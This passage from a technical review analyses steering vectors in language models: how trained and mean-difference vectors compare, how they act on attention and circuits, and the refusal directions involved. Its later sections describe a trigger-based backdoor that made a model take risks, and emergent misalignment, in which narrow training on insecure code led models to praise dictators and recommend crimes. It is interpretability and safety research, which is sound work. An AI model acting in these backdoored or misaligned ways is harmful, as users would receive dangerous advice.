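Mean differences are much more stable when only the sample of examples changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, it compared a vector computed from 500 pairs of answers with vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with subsets of 100 pairs and above 0.95 with subsets of 150.

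These figures are somewhat higher than the agreement we would expect between reruns, because each subset is part of the full set. If the pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.9 between the vectors from 100 pairs and the full 500 implies a cosine of about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100. For 150 pairs, a cosine of 0.95 with the full set implies about 0.86 between separate sets. Both estimates are still far above the agreement between the trained vectors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

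Averaging can produce a stable vector even when the individual pairs barely agree. If the differences for two pairs have an average cosine of r and all have similar lengths, then the averages of two separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Braun found that for the easiest behaviours to steer, individual difference vectors were typically about twice as long as their mean vector, which implies an r of about 0.25. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, which implies an r of at most about 0.06. With 100 pairs, the formula gives a cosine of 0.97 for r = 0.25 and 0.86 for r = 0.06.

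How well the individual differences agree with each other matters more for steering than how stable their average is. Tan and colleagues had already found that steering is much more reliable for some behaviours than others, and that some behaviours can't be steered at all. Braun tried to explain this variation. Across the 36 behaviours, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours whose individual differences agreed better with the mean difference. Overall, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

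Braun interprets the failures as a sign that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. In such cases, more examples would stabilise the average, but the individual pairs would still disagree. A good constant vector may then not exist, so it is unclear what a trained vector should match. However, the evidence is a correlation in one layer of one model, so another property of the datasets could cause both the disagreement and the weak steering.

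The vector depends much more on how the examples are written than on which examples are sampled. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction about the behaviour, five worked examples, or the answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from all seven types steered in the right direction on average, and no type was clearly the best.

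Sampling noise can't account for the lowest of these cosines. One type of prompt had an instruction but no answer, and another had an instruction and worked examples but no answer. For most behaviours, ten pairs of either type gave a vector whose cosine with the vector from all 500 pairs of that type was above 0.95, presumably because the pairs shared so much wording. But the vectors from the two types had a cosine of at most 0.44 with each other, so each includes something specific to its prompts that more data would not remove.

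Nguyen and colleagues computed contrastive vectors from the model's own responses and synthetic vectors from templates. Comparing them provides a similar test. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.80 in Gemma 3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen3.5 9B.

At layer 9, Qwen's contrastive vectors from GPQA and BBH had a cosine of 0.46, even though they came from different questions, so the Qwen result doesn't necessarily mean that its contrastive vector was pure noise. The vectors may have captured a real difference between Qwen's responses that the templates did not reproduce.

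This argument calls for caution, though, because two vectors that consist mainly of noise can have a large positive or negative cosine. Activations often vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, so sampling error in a mean difference falls mostly along those directions, with a random sign. In Gemma 3 4B, the contrastive vectors for two cues had a cosine of −0.84, which Nguyen and colleagues do not interpret. The two vectors came from different layers, 33 and 15, which makes the value even harder to interpret.

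The agreement in Gemma 3 12B is less likely to be this kind of accident. The contrastive vector had a high cosine similarity with the synthetic one, and the contrastive vectors for three of the four cues had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. The fourth cue's vector aligned with none of them, but it came from an earlier layer.

### Comparing the gaps with the noise

We can use Nguyen and colleagues' cosines to estimate how well the two methods should agree if all the vectors were noisy estimates of one direction. For Qwen, a cosine of −0.01 can't go into the formula, so the table uses the cosine between the GPQA and BBH contrastive vectors as the agreement between mean differences. The last column for Qwen covers only the contrastive vector.

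| Model | Trained vectors with each other | Mean differences with each other | Expected between methods | Largest measured between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

In Gemma 3 12B, the gap is far too large for independent errors to explain. A mean difference has a cosine of about 0.9 with the shared direction (0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.8). If the errors were independent, a trained vector would need a cosine of about 0.03 with that direction to have a cosine of 0.03 with a mean difference. Two such trained vectors would have almost no overlap, but their measured cosine is 0.43.

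The main doubt is whether the two trained vectors agree because of the behaviour or because they were trained on the same prompts. Training on a separate set of prompts would settle this. The gaps in the other two models support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because the agreement between their mean differences could be partly accidental. In all three models, the cosines come from GPQA, where steering had little or no clear effect with this cue.

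The author-style vectors of Popp and colleagues are harder to assess. Each contrastive vector used only three of an author's abstracts. If individual abstracts agreed about as well as Braun's pairs did, two vectors from separate sets of three abstracts would have a cosine of only 0.16 to 0.5. This noise should shrink a positive average cosine towards zero, so it probably doesn't explain why the measured averages were slightly negative. But one network produced all the trained vectors, so they may share the same error. Only retraining the network would show how much they vary between training runs.

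There are no reruns of the adapters or the probes for Hsu and colleagues' eleven tasks. In Qwen, each adapter has an estimated cosine of about 0.3 with the part the adapters share. If noise alone explained the average cosine of 0.02 between LoRA and the probe, the probe would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with that part, and two probes trained on different prompts would be almost perpendicular. That would be surprising, since the probe directions steered much better than random ones at a fixed strength. It is possible in principle, though, because many different directions can separate a small set of prompts. Training the probes on two separate halves of the prompts, and the adapters on several sets of ten examples, would show how much of the gap is noise.

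## Whether different directions act through the same mechanism

Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still work through the same mechanism if later layers turn them into nearly the same change. For example, if later layers multiply the component along (1, 1) by 10 and leave the component along (1, −1) unchanged, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

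Researchers have tested for this in three ways:

- They run the same text with each vector and compare the changes in a later layer's activations.
- They train a second vector that must stay perpendicular to the first, and check whether it works as well.
- They steer the model but restore some of its components, such as the queries of an attention layer, to the values they have without steering. If the effect disappears, it depended on those components.

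Tests of whether directions act through the same mechanism need controls. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors with other vectors rescaled to the same length. In a Qwen model, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.54, while the vector for a different task had an effect of 0.67 and a random vector 0.18. In a Llama model, the vector for the different task had no clear effect. These vectors were much longer than the model's natural changes in activation. At such lengths, two directions may have the same effect only because the model responds to many structured directions.

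### Reasoning vectors trained at different layers

In 2025, Sinii and colleagues trained bias adapters for mathematics that added one vector at every layer. Across 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the adapters scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors resembled programming terms at layer 2, words such as "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17, and connectors such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. This could mean that each layer's vector has a different effect, but the researchers acknowledge that comparing a vector with the vocabulary doesn't account for what later layers do to it.

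In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time, again by reinforcement learning and starting from zero. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector, any other layer | 35.1–40.1% | 20.1–24.7% |
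| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The range for Qwen leaves out layers 23 and 24, where accuracy was only about 21%. The researchers traced this to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which limits the vector's effect.

Most layers worked about equally well, which may be because an early vector turns into the later layer's vector as it passes through the model. To test this, the researchers measured how each vector changed the activations at every later layer and compared that change with the vector they had trained there. In Qwen, the change from the layer-14 vector had an average cosine of 0.53 with the trained vector at layer 15, 0.23 at layer 17 and 0.11 at layer 20. The standard deviation for random pairs at this width is 0.017, so the later values are low but above chance.

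The first of these numbers is also evidence about how reproducible training is, because the vectors for neighbouring layers came from separate runs. After one layer of processing, their cosine was between 0.3 and 0.7 for all but two pairs in Qwen, and between 0.17 and 0.29 in the first half of Llama. Long training starting from zero apparently finds fairly similar directions in separate runs, at least in Qwen. The low cosines between Wang and colleagues' seeds therefore seem less likely to be a general property of trained vectors.

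The results are quite different at the output of the final layer. Sinii and colleagues averaged the change each vector caused there, which let them compare vectors from different layers in the same space. In Qwen, the average changes from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other and formed two clusters, layers 0–17 and layers 18–26. The average change from the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

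Later layers make the changes from the layer-14 and layer-19 vectors more similar. At layer 19, the change from the layer-14 vector has a cosine of 0.13 with the layer-19 vector, averaged over individual tokens. These per-token changes have a cosine of 0.63 with their mean, so the mean change should have a cosine of about 0.13/0.63 = 0.21 with the layer-19 vector. By the output, the mean changes from the two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.75 with each other.

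The last layer's vector works more simply. No later layer processes it, so it can only raise the scores of the vocabulary items it resembles. In Qwen, the top item was "To", and the vector mainly raised its probability as the first word of the answer. Starting the answer with "To" without steering gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. A vector can therefore get half of the benefit of full training largely by making a good opening word more likely.

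These comparisons are less conclusive about the other layers. Sinii and colleagues sampled answers at random from the model's predictions. The unsteered Qwen model's accuracy was 14.3% with this method, but 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token. More confident predictions could therefore account for up to half of the gain from a typical single vector. Vectors that increase confidence might also produce similar average changes at the output, even if their other effects differ. Confidence isn't the whole explanation, because the vectors still gave large gains when the model always chose the most probable token. But Sinii and colleagues did not compare the output changes with those from random vectors or vectors trained for another task.

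Two vectors could have the same average effect and still change individual tokens differently. At the final layer, the changes at individual tokens had cosines of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 with their average. For an early vector with a cosine of 0.57, the component along the average direction makes up only about a third of the squared length of a typical change.

A similar pattern appears for vectors that imitate the effect of a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that different methods of training vectors at all layers together find vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, even at layers where the resulting activations closely match those from the prompt. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, vectors trained at a single layer were more similar to each other, and nearly perpendicular to those from all-layer training. As with Hsu and colleagues' adapters, when many layers are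 trained together, no single layer's vector has to produce the behaviour by itself.

### Training a vector perpendicular to the first

Sinii and colleagues also trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original one and to each other. None matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. Jacob and Turner had earlier reported more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code, so the number of working directions may depend heavily on the task. Many different changes could lead a model to write code, whereas solving a mathematics problem requires a long series of correct steps.

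This result limits but doesn't refute Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors have the same effect. They reason that if z has no effect on the output, v + z works as well as v. Unlike a vector perpendicular to v, v + z still contains all of v.

Suppose that v consists only of directions that affect the output, and that the model responds linearly. Any vector with exactly the same effect then has the form v + z, where z has no effect and is perpendicular to v. Its product with v is

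(v + z)·v = ‖v‖²

which can't be zero. No perpendicular vector could match v, even if the model had thousands of directions with no effect. Plain gradient descent from zero produces a v of this kind, because it never adds anything along those directions.

But Sinii and colleagues used Adam, which does add such parts. Suppose that only one direction matters, and that v has a cosine of 0.8 with it, as it would after Adam's first step. A vector perpendicular to v can then have a cosine of up to 0.6 with that direction, and would match v's effect if it were 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as long. Training should find such a vector easily, but it found nothing as good. This is some evidence against the idea that one direction matters and the rest have no effect. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how much of the original vector affected the output.

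The experiment is better evidence against the claim that the model has many separate ways to improve its reasoning and that training picks one arbitrarily. If that were true, losing one direction at layer 14 would hardly matter. For this task, the original vector seems to use something that the alternatives can't fully replace. A mean-difference vector might also use it, since two vectors can share an important component and still have low cosine similarity.

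### Restoring the connections between components

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) directly compared the mechanisms of trained and mean-difference vectors. They studied refusal with three vectors: the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, a vector trained with ordinary language modelling, and a vector trained with a preference objective. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they added all three at the same layer.

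The researchers treated the model as a network of connections between attention layers, MLPs and the final output. They ran the model on the same text with and without steering and looked at the tokens where the two runs predicted different words. For each connection, they used gradients to estimate how much replacing its unsteered value with its steered one would favour the steered run's word over the unsteered run's. They collected the most important connections into a circuit.

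To test a circuit, Cheng and colleagues steered the model and held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. If m is the lead of the steered word over the unsteered one, the share of the effect that the circuit preserves is

(m(circuit) − m(unsteered)) / (m(fully steered) − m(unsteered))

For the mean-difference vector, keeping about 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama preserved at least 85% of the effect. The circuits for the trained vectors were similar in size.

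At least about 90% of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one, compared with at most about 15% for random sets of connections of the same sizes. The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Steering with one vector kept most of its effect when only the connections found with another vector were left in place, while random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of it.

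The trained and mean-difference vectors for refusal had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42. They are still related, since even in Gemma, the narrower of the two models, 0.10 is almost five standard deviations above zero. But the cosines alone greatly understate how similar the vectors' effects are. Unlike the GPQA comparison for cue acknowledgment, this one uses only examples where steering changed the behaviour, so two ineffective vectors can't explain the agreement.

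Some of the disagreement may lie in coordinates that have little effect. Cheng and colleagues could set up to 85–96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the important coordinates. If two vectors matched perfectly on the coordinates that hold a share f of each one's squared length, and were unrelated elsewhere, their cosine would be f. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 could therefore match perfectly on every coordinate that affects refusal.

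The experiment's main weakness is that its control, random circuits, is easy to outperform, because most connections probably have little influence on the answer. A vector for another behaviour, added at the same layer, might use many of the same connections because they carry most information to the output. The results from Qwen in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* make this a real concern. A connection can also carry different information for different steering vectors, since it transmits a vector rather than a single number. Comparing the directions of the changes inside the shared circuit would show whether the steering vectors use it in the same way.

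### Vectors that change where a model looks

A vector can act through attention in two different ways. It can change a token's query, which is matched against other tokens' keys to determine how much the token attends to each of them. It can also change the values, which determine what information the token receives.

The first route can explain how the constant vector that Wang and colleagues added at the last token made the model take risks only when the prompt contained the trigger. Let h be the activation at the last token, W_Q the matrix that turns it into a query, and k_j the key at an earlier token j. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the attention score is

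(W_Q h)·k_j / √d_k

where d_k is the length of the key. Adding v to h changes this score by (W_Q v)·k_j / √d_k. Although v is the same for every prompt, the change depends on the key. If it is 3 at a trigger token and zero elsewhere, an attention weight of 1% on the trigger rises to about 17%. If the trigger's value happens to promote risky choices, the model becomes risky when the trigger is there and stays cautious when it isn't.

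Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the last token's queries to their unsteered values, from a given layer up to the final one. When they restored the queries at every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This suggests that the vector needs to change the queries, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. But restoring the queries at all layers also removes changes that the vector caused indirectly, for instance through an MLP. A more direct test would be to check whether (W_Q v)·k_j is unusually large at the trigger.

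A mean difference is more likely to insert content than to change where the model attends. The mean difference for codenames, for example, inserted the real name's activation. For the backdoor, subtracting activations on cautious answers from activations on risky ones should give a direction for risk, and adding it would presumably make the model riskier with or without the trigger. Training could instead find a vector that detects the trigger, because the loss rewards any vector that produces the right answer. The two vectors would then differ in effect as well as direction. This is only a prediction, because Wang and colleagues did not compute a mean difference for this task.

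How a vector can work also depends on which tokens it is added to. A vector added only to the prompt can influence later tokens through the keys and values stored for the prompt, or through words the model has already generated. A vector added to the whole sequence can change each new token directly. Bao and colleagues compared the two for one concept, references to dates and publication information, while Gemma 2 2B answered a question about making a cake. With the whole-sequence vector, three of the eight attention heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the content of the question and attended mostly to the first token. With the prompt-only vector, the attention patterns stayed close to normal.

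This gives a plausible reason for the low cosines between the two kinds of vector, but the evidence comes from one concept, one question and one layer. The whole-sequence vectors also did more damage to other abilities. Gemma's accuracy on a small set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 79% to 6–11% with whole-sequence vectors and to about 50% with prompt-only ones. Disrupted attention could be the cause, but steering strength also matters. Halving the strength of the whole-sequence vectors raised accuracy to 28–34%.

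Other trained vectors hardly depend on changes in attention patterns. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered values, refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three models. Almost all of the most important connections led to values, MLPs and the final output rather than to queries or keys. For refusal, both trained and mean-difference vectors therefore seem to mainly change the information the model passes on, rather than where it attends.

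The same holds for the reasoning vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer, which is followed by only one block. Sinii and colleagues added this vector to the inputs of different parts of that block. Adding it to the query or key of any single head had little effect. Adding it after attention, so that only the MLP and the output received it, kept more than half of the gain, and adding it to the values of one head made up the rest.

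Attention weights always sum to 1, so if every token's value shifts by W_V s, that head's weighted average also shifts by W_V s, whatever the attention pattern. The shift adds a fixed vector that training could also have placed directly in the residual stream. A vector trained after attention reached 38.8%, slightly above the original's 36.9%. In Llama, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the remainder. Vectors at earlier layers pass through many more attention layers, and their mechanism is still unclear.

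### Perpendicular and independent refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that affect refusal but differ as much as possible from the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They trained directions by gradient descent in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, at the layer where they had computed the mean difference. When they scaled both directions to the same length and added them separately to activations on harmless prompts, the trained direction induced refusal slightly more often than the mean difference in most models.

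The researchers did not report the cosine similarity between the freely trained direction and the mean difference, but they also trained a direction perpendicular to the mean difference, and it controls refusal too. However, the training targets were responses the model gave while steered with the mean difference, so even the perpendicular direction was trained to reproduce the mean difference's effects.

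They also found whole regions of effective directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the basis vectors b are perpendicular and no coefficient λ is negative. The restriction on the coefficients matters because −b would have the opposite effect to b. Training adjusts the basis vectors so that random directions inside the cone work as well as the basis vectors themselves. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

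A cone explains how two good refusal vectors can be perpendicular, but it doesn't predict that they usually will be. No two directions in a cone have a negative cosine, and two random directions from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.70. Even with very many dimensions, the average would be about 0.64. If trained and mean-difference vectors were typical members of one cone, their cosines should be much higher than the near-zero values found for cue acknowledgment and author style. Those vectors would have to lie near different edges of the cone, contain large parts that don't affect the behaviour, or work through separate mechanisms.

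Perpendicular directions can still interact inside a model. Removing the component along u from an activation doesn't change its component along a perpendicular direction w at that point, but later layers may have used the u component to compute something along w. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the mean difference or the perpendicular trained direction weakened the other's representation in later layers.

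The researchers therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. In training, they approximate this by penalizing the squared change in these cosines, averaged over the first 90% of the layers.

With this penalty, they trained five directions, each independent of the mean difference and the earlier directions. All five affected refusal more than random vectors did, but the effect weakened as the number of constraints increased. When the researchers combined directions in Gemma 2 2B, the effects added up, which suggests that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. Combining mean differences from several layers brought no such improvement.

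Different training constraints may explain the apparent conflict between these results and Cheng and colleagues' finding that trained and mean-difference vectors share a circuit. Both studies included Gemma 2 2B, but Cheng and colleagues let the trained vector point in any direction, while Wollschläger and colleagues penalised every overlap with the mean difference, including overlap that appeared only in later layers. A model could have several refusal mechanisms, with unconstrained training usually finding the one that the mean difference also acts through. Finding the circuit for one of the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B would test this. If it also overlapped with the mean difference's circuit by 90%, then either the directions are less independent than their cosines suggest, or shared connections are too coarse a measure to tell mechanisms apart.

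## Directions taken from the activations of fine-tuned models

Researchers can read the output direction of a single-layer rank-one or bias adapter directly from its weights. A higher-rank adapter on every layer has no such single direction, and neither does a fully fine-tuned model, so researchers take directions from the activations of these models instead. They do this in two ways that are easy to confuse because papers call both results a "misalignment direction".

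### Output directions, shifts and contrasts

An activation shift is the difference between two models' average activations on the same text, the fine-tuned model's minus the original's. A contrast is the fine-tuned model's average activation on bad answers minus its average on good answers, so it is a mean-difference vector computed after training.

For a rank-one adapter on the last MLP matrix of one layer, with no normalisation step after it, we can write out how the three directions are related at that layer. The adapter adds α(A·x)B at each token, so the shift is

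s = αāB

where ā is the average of A·x. The shift and the output direction therefore lie on the same line. On a fixed set of answers, the contrast is

c = c₀ + α(ā_bad − ā_good)B

where c₀ is the contrast in the original model on the same answers, and the two averages of A·x are for bad and good answers. Only the difference between them enters the contrast. A bias adapter adds the same vector to both kinds of answer, so it cancels out and c equals c₀.

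Suppose an adapter adds 5 units of B on bad answers and 4 on good ones, and c₀ has length 10 and is perpendicular to B. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the shift is 4.5 units along B. The contrast is c₀ plus one unit of B, so its cosine with B is only 0.10, even though B causes every change in the model's behaviour.

The relation holds less exactly in later layers, which can turn the same shift into different changes on different text. The fine-tuned model also often writes the answers itself, so two contrasts can differ because the answers differ. But the equation shows that two fine-tuned models can have similar contrasts because both inherit c₀ from the original model.

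### Two cases of moderate agreement

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a cue for a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." The base version of Llama-3.1-8B rarely does this in chat format, but a version fine-tuned as an assistant often does.

The first shift is the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations just before the answer. The second, which comes from context alone, is the base model's activation with eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, minus its activation without them. None of the prompts used to compute the shifts contained a cue. Gupta and colleagues then added each shift to the base model's activations on prompts that did. Where the table gives two values, they are for layers 12 and 14.

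| Vector added | Cosine with the fine-tuning shift | Answers that followed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning shift | 1 | 87% and 88% |
| Context shift | 0.64 and 0.72 | 53% and 62% |
| Fine-tuning shift on prompts without multiple-choice questions | 0.70 and 0.68 | 28% |
| Random vector | about 0 | 18% and 17% |

Without steering, the base model followed the cue 18% of the time and the fine-tuned model 78%. The context shift and the fine-tuning shift on other prompts have about the same cosine similarity to the main shift, but the context shift had a large effect and the other had little. Gupta and colleagues conclude that one can learn little from the cosine alone.

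This is geometrically possible because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other (the lowest possible cosine between them is 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02). All three shifts may share a large component that reflects a general move into the role of an assistant, while the component that makes the model follow cues lies in a different direction. The vectors may also differ in length, which affects how strongly they steer.

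Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared a training update with a mean difference for refusal. The experiment used OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and went as follows:

1. Pair a harmful prompt with a completion, such as a refusal, and compute the loss on the completion's first token.
2. Take one small gradient step on the model's weights, using only this example.
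3. Record how the step changes the activation just before the answer.

The result is an activation shift from a single step on a single example. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and D is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights, the change is approximately

−ηDDᵀg

A bias adapter would start along −g instead. The factor DDᵀ converts a linear function into a displacement and amplifies directions in which the weights can easily move the activation. Updating the weights can therefore move activations in a different direction from updating the activations directly.

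At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had a mean absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, again the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Random vectors would give about 0.018. The main axis also had a cosine of 0.96 with the average change, so it describes the typical update well. As expected, training on refusals moved activations towards the refusal direction, while training on random English words moved them away from it.

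This is higher than the 0.10 to 0.42 that Cheng and colleagues found between trained refusal vectors and the mean difference. However, Labunets computed the updates in the finished model, which already depended on the refusal direction. The result shows that further training would reuse the direction, but it is only indirect evidence about how the direction arose. Earlier versions of the model add some support. Ablating the mean difference hardly affected the base model, which rarely refused, but a working refusal direction was present after the first stage of assistant training and stayed similar in later stages.

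The first words of refusals help explain why the updates lie so close to one axis. At the last layer, the gradient for a refusal that starts with token r is

g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector for that token, W contains the output vectors for the whole vocabulary, and p lists the predicted probabilities. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term −w_r. Labunets measured concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the part along their strongest axis. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie on one line. For 60 prompts, it was only about 1 to 3, both for the updates and for the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the harmless average.

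Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. More variety raised the stable rank and made ablating the mean difference less effective. A single mean difference therefore seems to capture a trained behaviour better when the training completions are more repetitive.

### How narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

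Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model acquires from training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to answer coding requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

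A single rank-one adapter is enough to cause the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a set-up from Turner and colleagues. After they trained one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to eight harmless questions far more often.

The adapter's form helps explain why the behaviour can spread to other topics. Training makes B promote risky advice on financial questions, and because the training data contain only those questions, the loss doesn't penalise an adapter that adds B on every topic. Training also fits A to financial questions, so A·x should be largest on prompts that resemble them.

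*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation, calculated after averaging prompts in groups of up to 20, had a mean of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

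A bias adapter has no A to limit where it acts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dunefsky and Cohan trained a bias vector on a single example. A vector that made the model write vulnerable code also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The gradient averages only over the tokens of one completion, so the vector could easily include details of that example, but it must also have promoted something more general than a particular security flaw.

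Cao and colleagues used the activation shift instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the shift over the tokens of 6,000 coding requests, and added three times this vector to the original model. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Overall, it gave them more often than the fine-tuned model did, and they contained less irrelevant code.

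These benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether a model complies, whereas emergent misalignment usually means harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on StrongREJECT, one of these benchmarks, in models that did misbehave on harmless questions. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened refusal. The shift clearly makes the model more compliant, but greater compliance alone doesn't show that the shift points along a misalignment direction.

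### The shift compared with the contrast

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, both with adapters of different ranks and by updating all the weights. They measured the cosine between the shift, which they computed from a fixed set of prompts, and the contrast, which they computed from misaligned and aligned answers in models trained with adapters.

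| Training method | Cosine of shift with contrast | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| Rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| All weights | −0.10 | 0.3% |

A cosine of 0.17 is about 12 standard deviations above zero at this model's width of 5,120, but the shared component accounts for only 3% of the shift's squared length. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports similar values for a smaller Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The main feature learned for the difference between the fine-tuned and original models had cosines of about 0.17 with two contrastive persona vectors.

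Most of the shift in Drake and Eberstadt's models is unrelated to bad code. They also computed the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned model, and the shifts had cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with it, whether the training code was secure or insecure and whether they trained an adapter or all the weights. Fine-tuning on code thus partly undid the earlier instruction tuning, and this accounts for 56–64% of each shift's squared length. If we remove that part and assume that the instruction-tuning direction is perpendicular to the direction we are comparing the shift with, the cosine for the rank-32 adapter rises from 0.11 to about 0.17.

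With rank-32 adapters, the small part along the contrast distinguishes the two kinds of training data. The cosine with the contrast was 0.11 to 0.15 after training on insecure code and about zero after training on secure code. With full fine-tuning, the cosine averaged −0.07 over four random seeds for both insecure and secure code, so the negative value is not specific to insecure code.

Some of the positive cosine could come from computing the contrast in models trained with adapters on insecure code. If the adapter acts more strongly on bad answers, the contrast contains a multiple of B. The shift also contains B, so the two would overlap even if c₀ were unrelated to the shift. Computing the contrast for the same answers in the original model would remove this overlap.

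Drake and Eberstadt projected the adapters' weight updates onto the contrast direction and compared the result with random updates of the same size. For the instruction-tuned model, the projection was 3.7 times chance for adapters trained on insecure code and 1.7 times chance for those trained on secure code. They don't report a cosine between the contrast and an adapter's output direction, but at this width, 3.7 times chance corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.05 if the projection measures length, or about 0.03 if it measures squared length. The vectors that the adapters add are therefore nearly orthogonal to the contrast direction, though they overlap with it more than random vectors would.

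The contrast direction also has some causal effect. Drake and Eberstadt took it from a fine-tuned base model and added it to a model that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own contrast direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while ablating random directions had almost no effect.

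A further experiment gives better evidence that training itself uses the direction. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the contrast direction. The model then gave 50% misaligned answers, compared with 24% after ordinary training and 16–19% when they steered along random directions. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing harder in the opposite direction. If so, the contrast direction matters to training even though it would make up only a small part of the total shift.

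Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training on bad code uses such a direction because a low-rank adapter, with too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, reuses a general representation of misbehaviour that the model already has. Misaligned answers became less common as rank increased, which fits this account. But in the same experiment, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gave few misaligned answers at every rank, so the pattern may be specific to the largest model.

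### One misalignment direction or several

Soligo and colleagues proposed that models trained on different bad datasets converge on one misalignment direction. Li and colleagues report that this claim is based on contrasts computed inside each fine-tuned model, with cosines mostly above 0.8. It is therefore little evidence of whether contrasts agree with output directions or shifts.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found similar agreement in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and computed the contrast between harmful and harmless answers in each model. The cosines between these contrasts were 0.65–0.81 among the models trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and 0.70–0.72 between the medical model and the models trained on legal and security advice.

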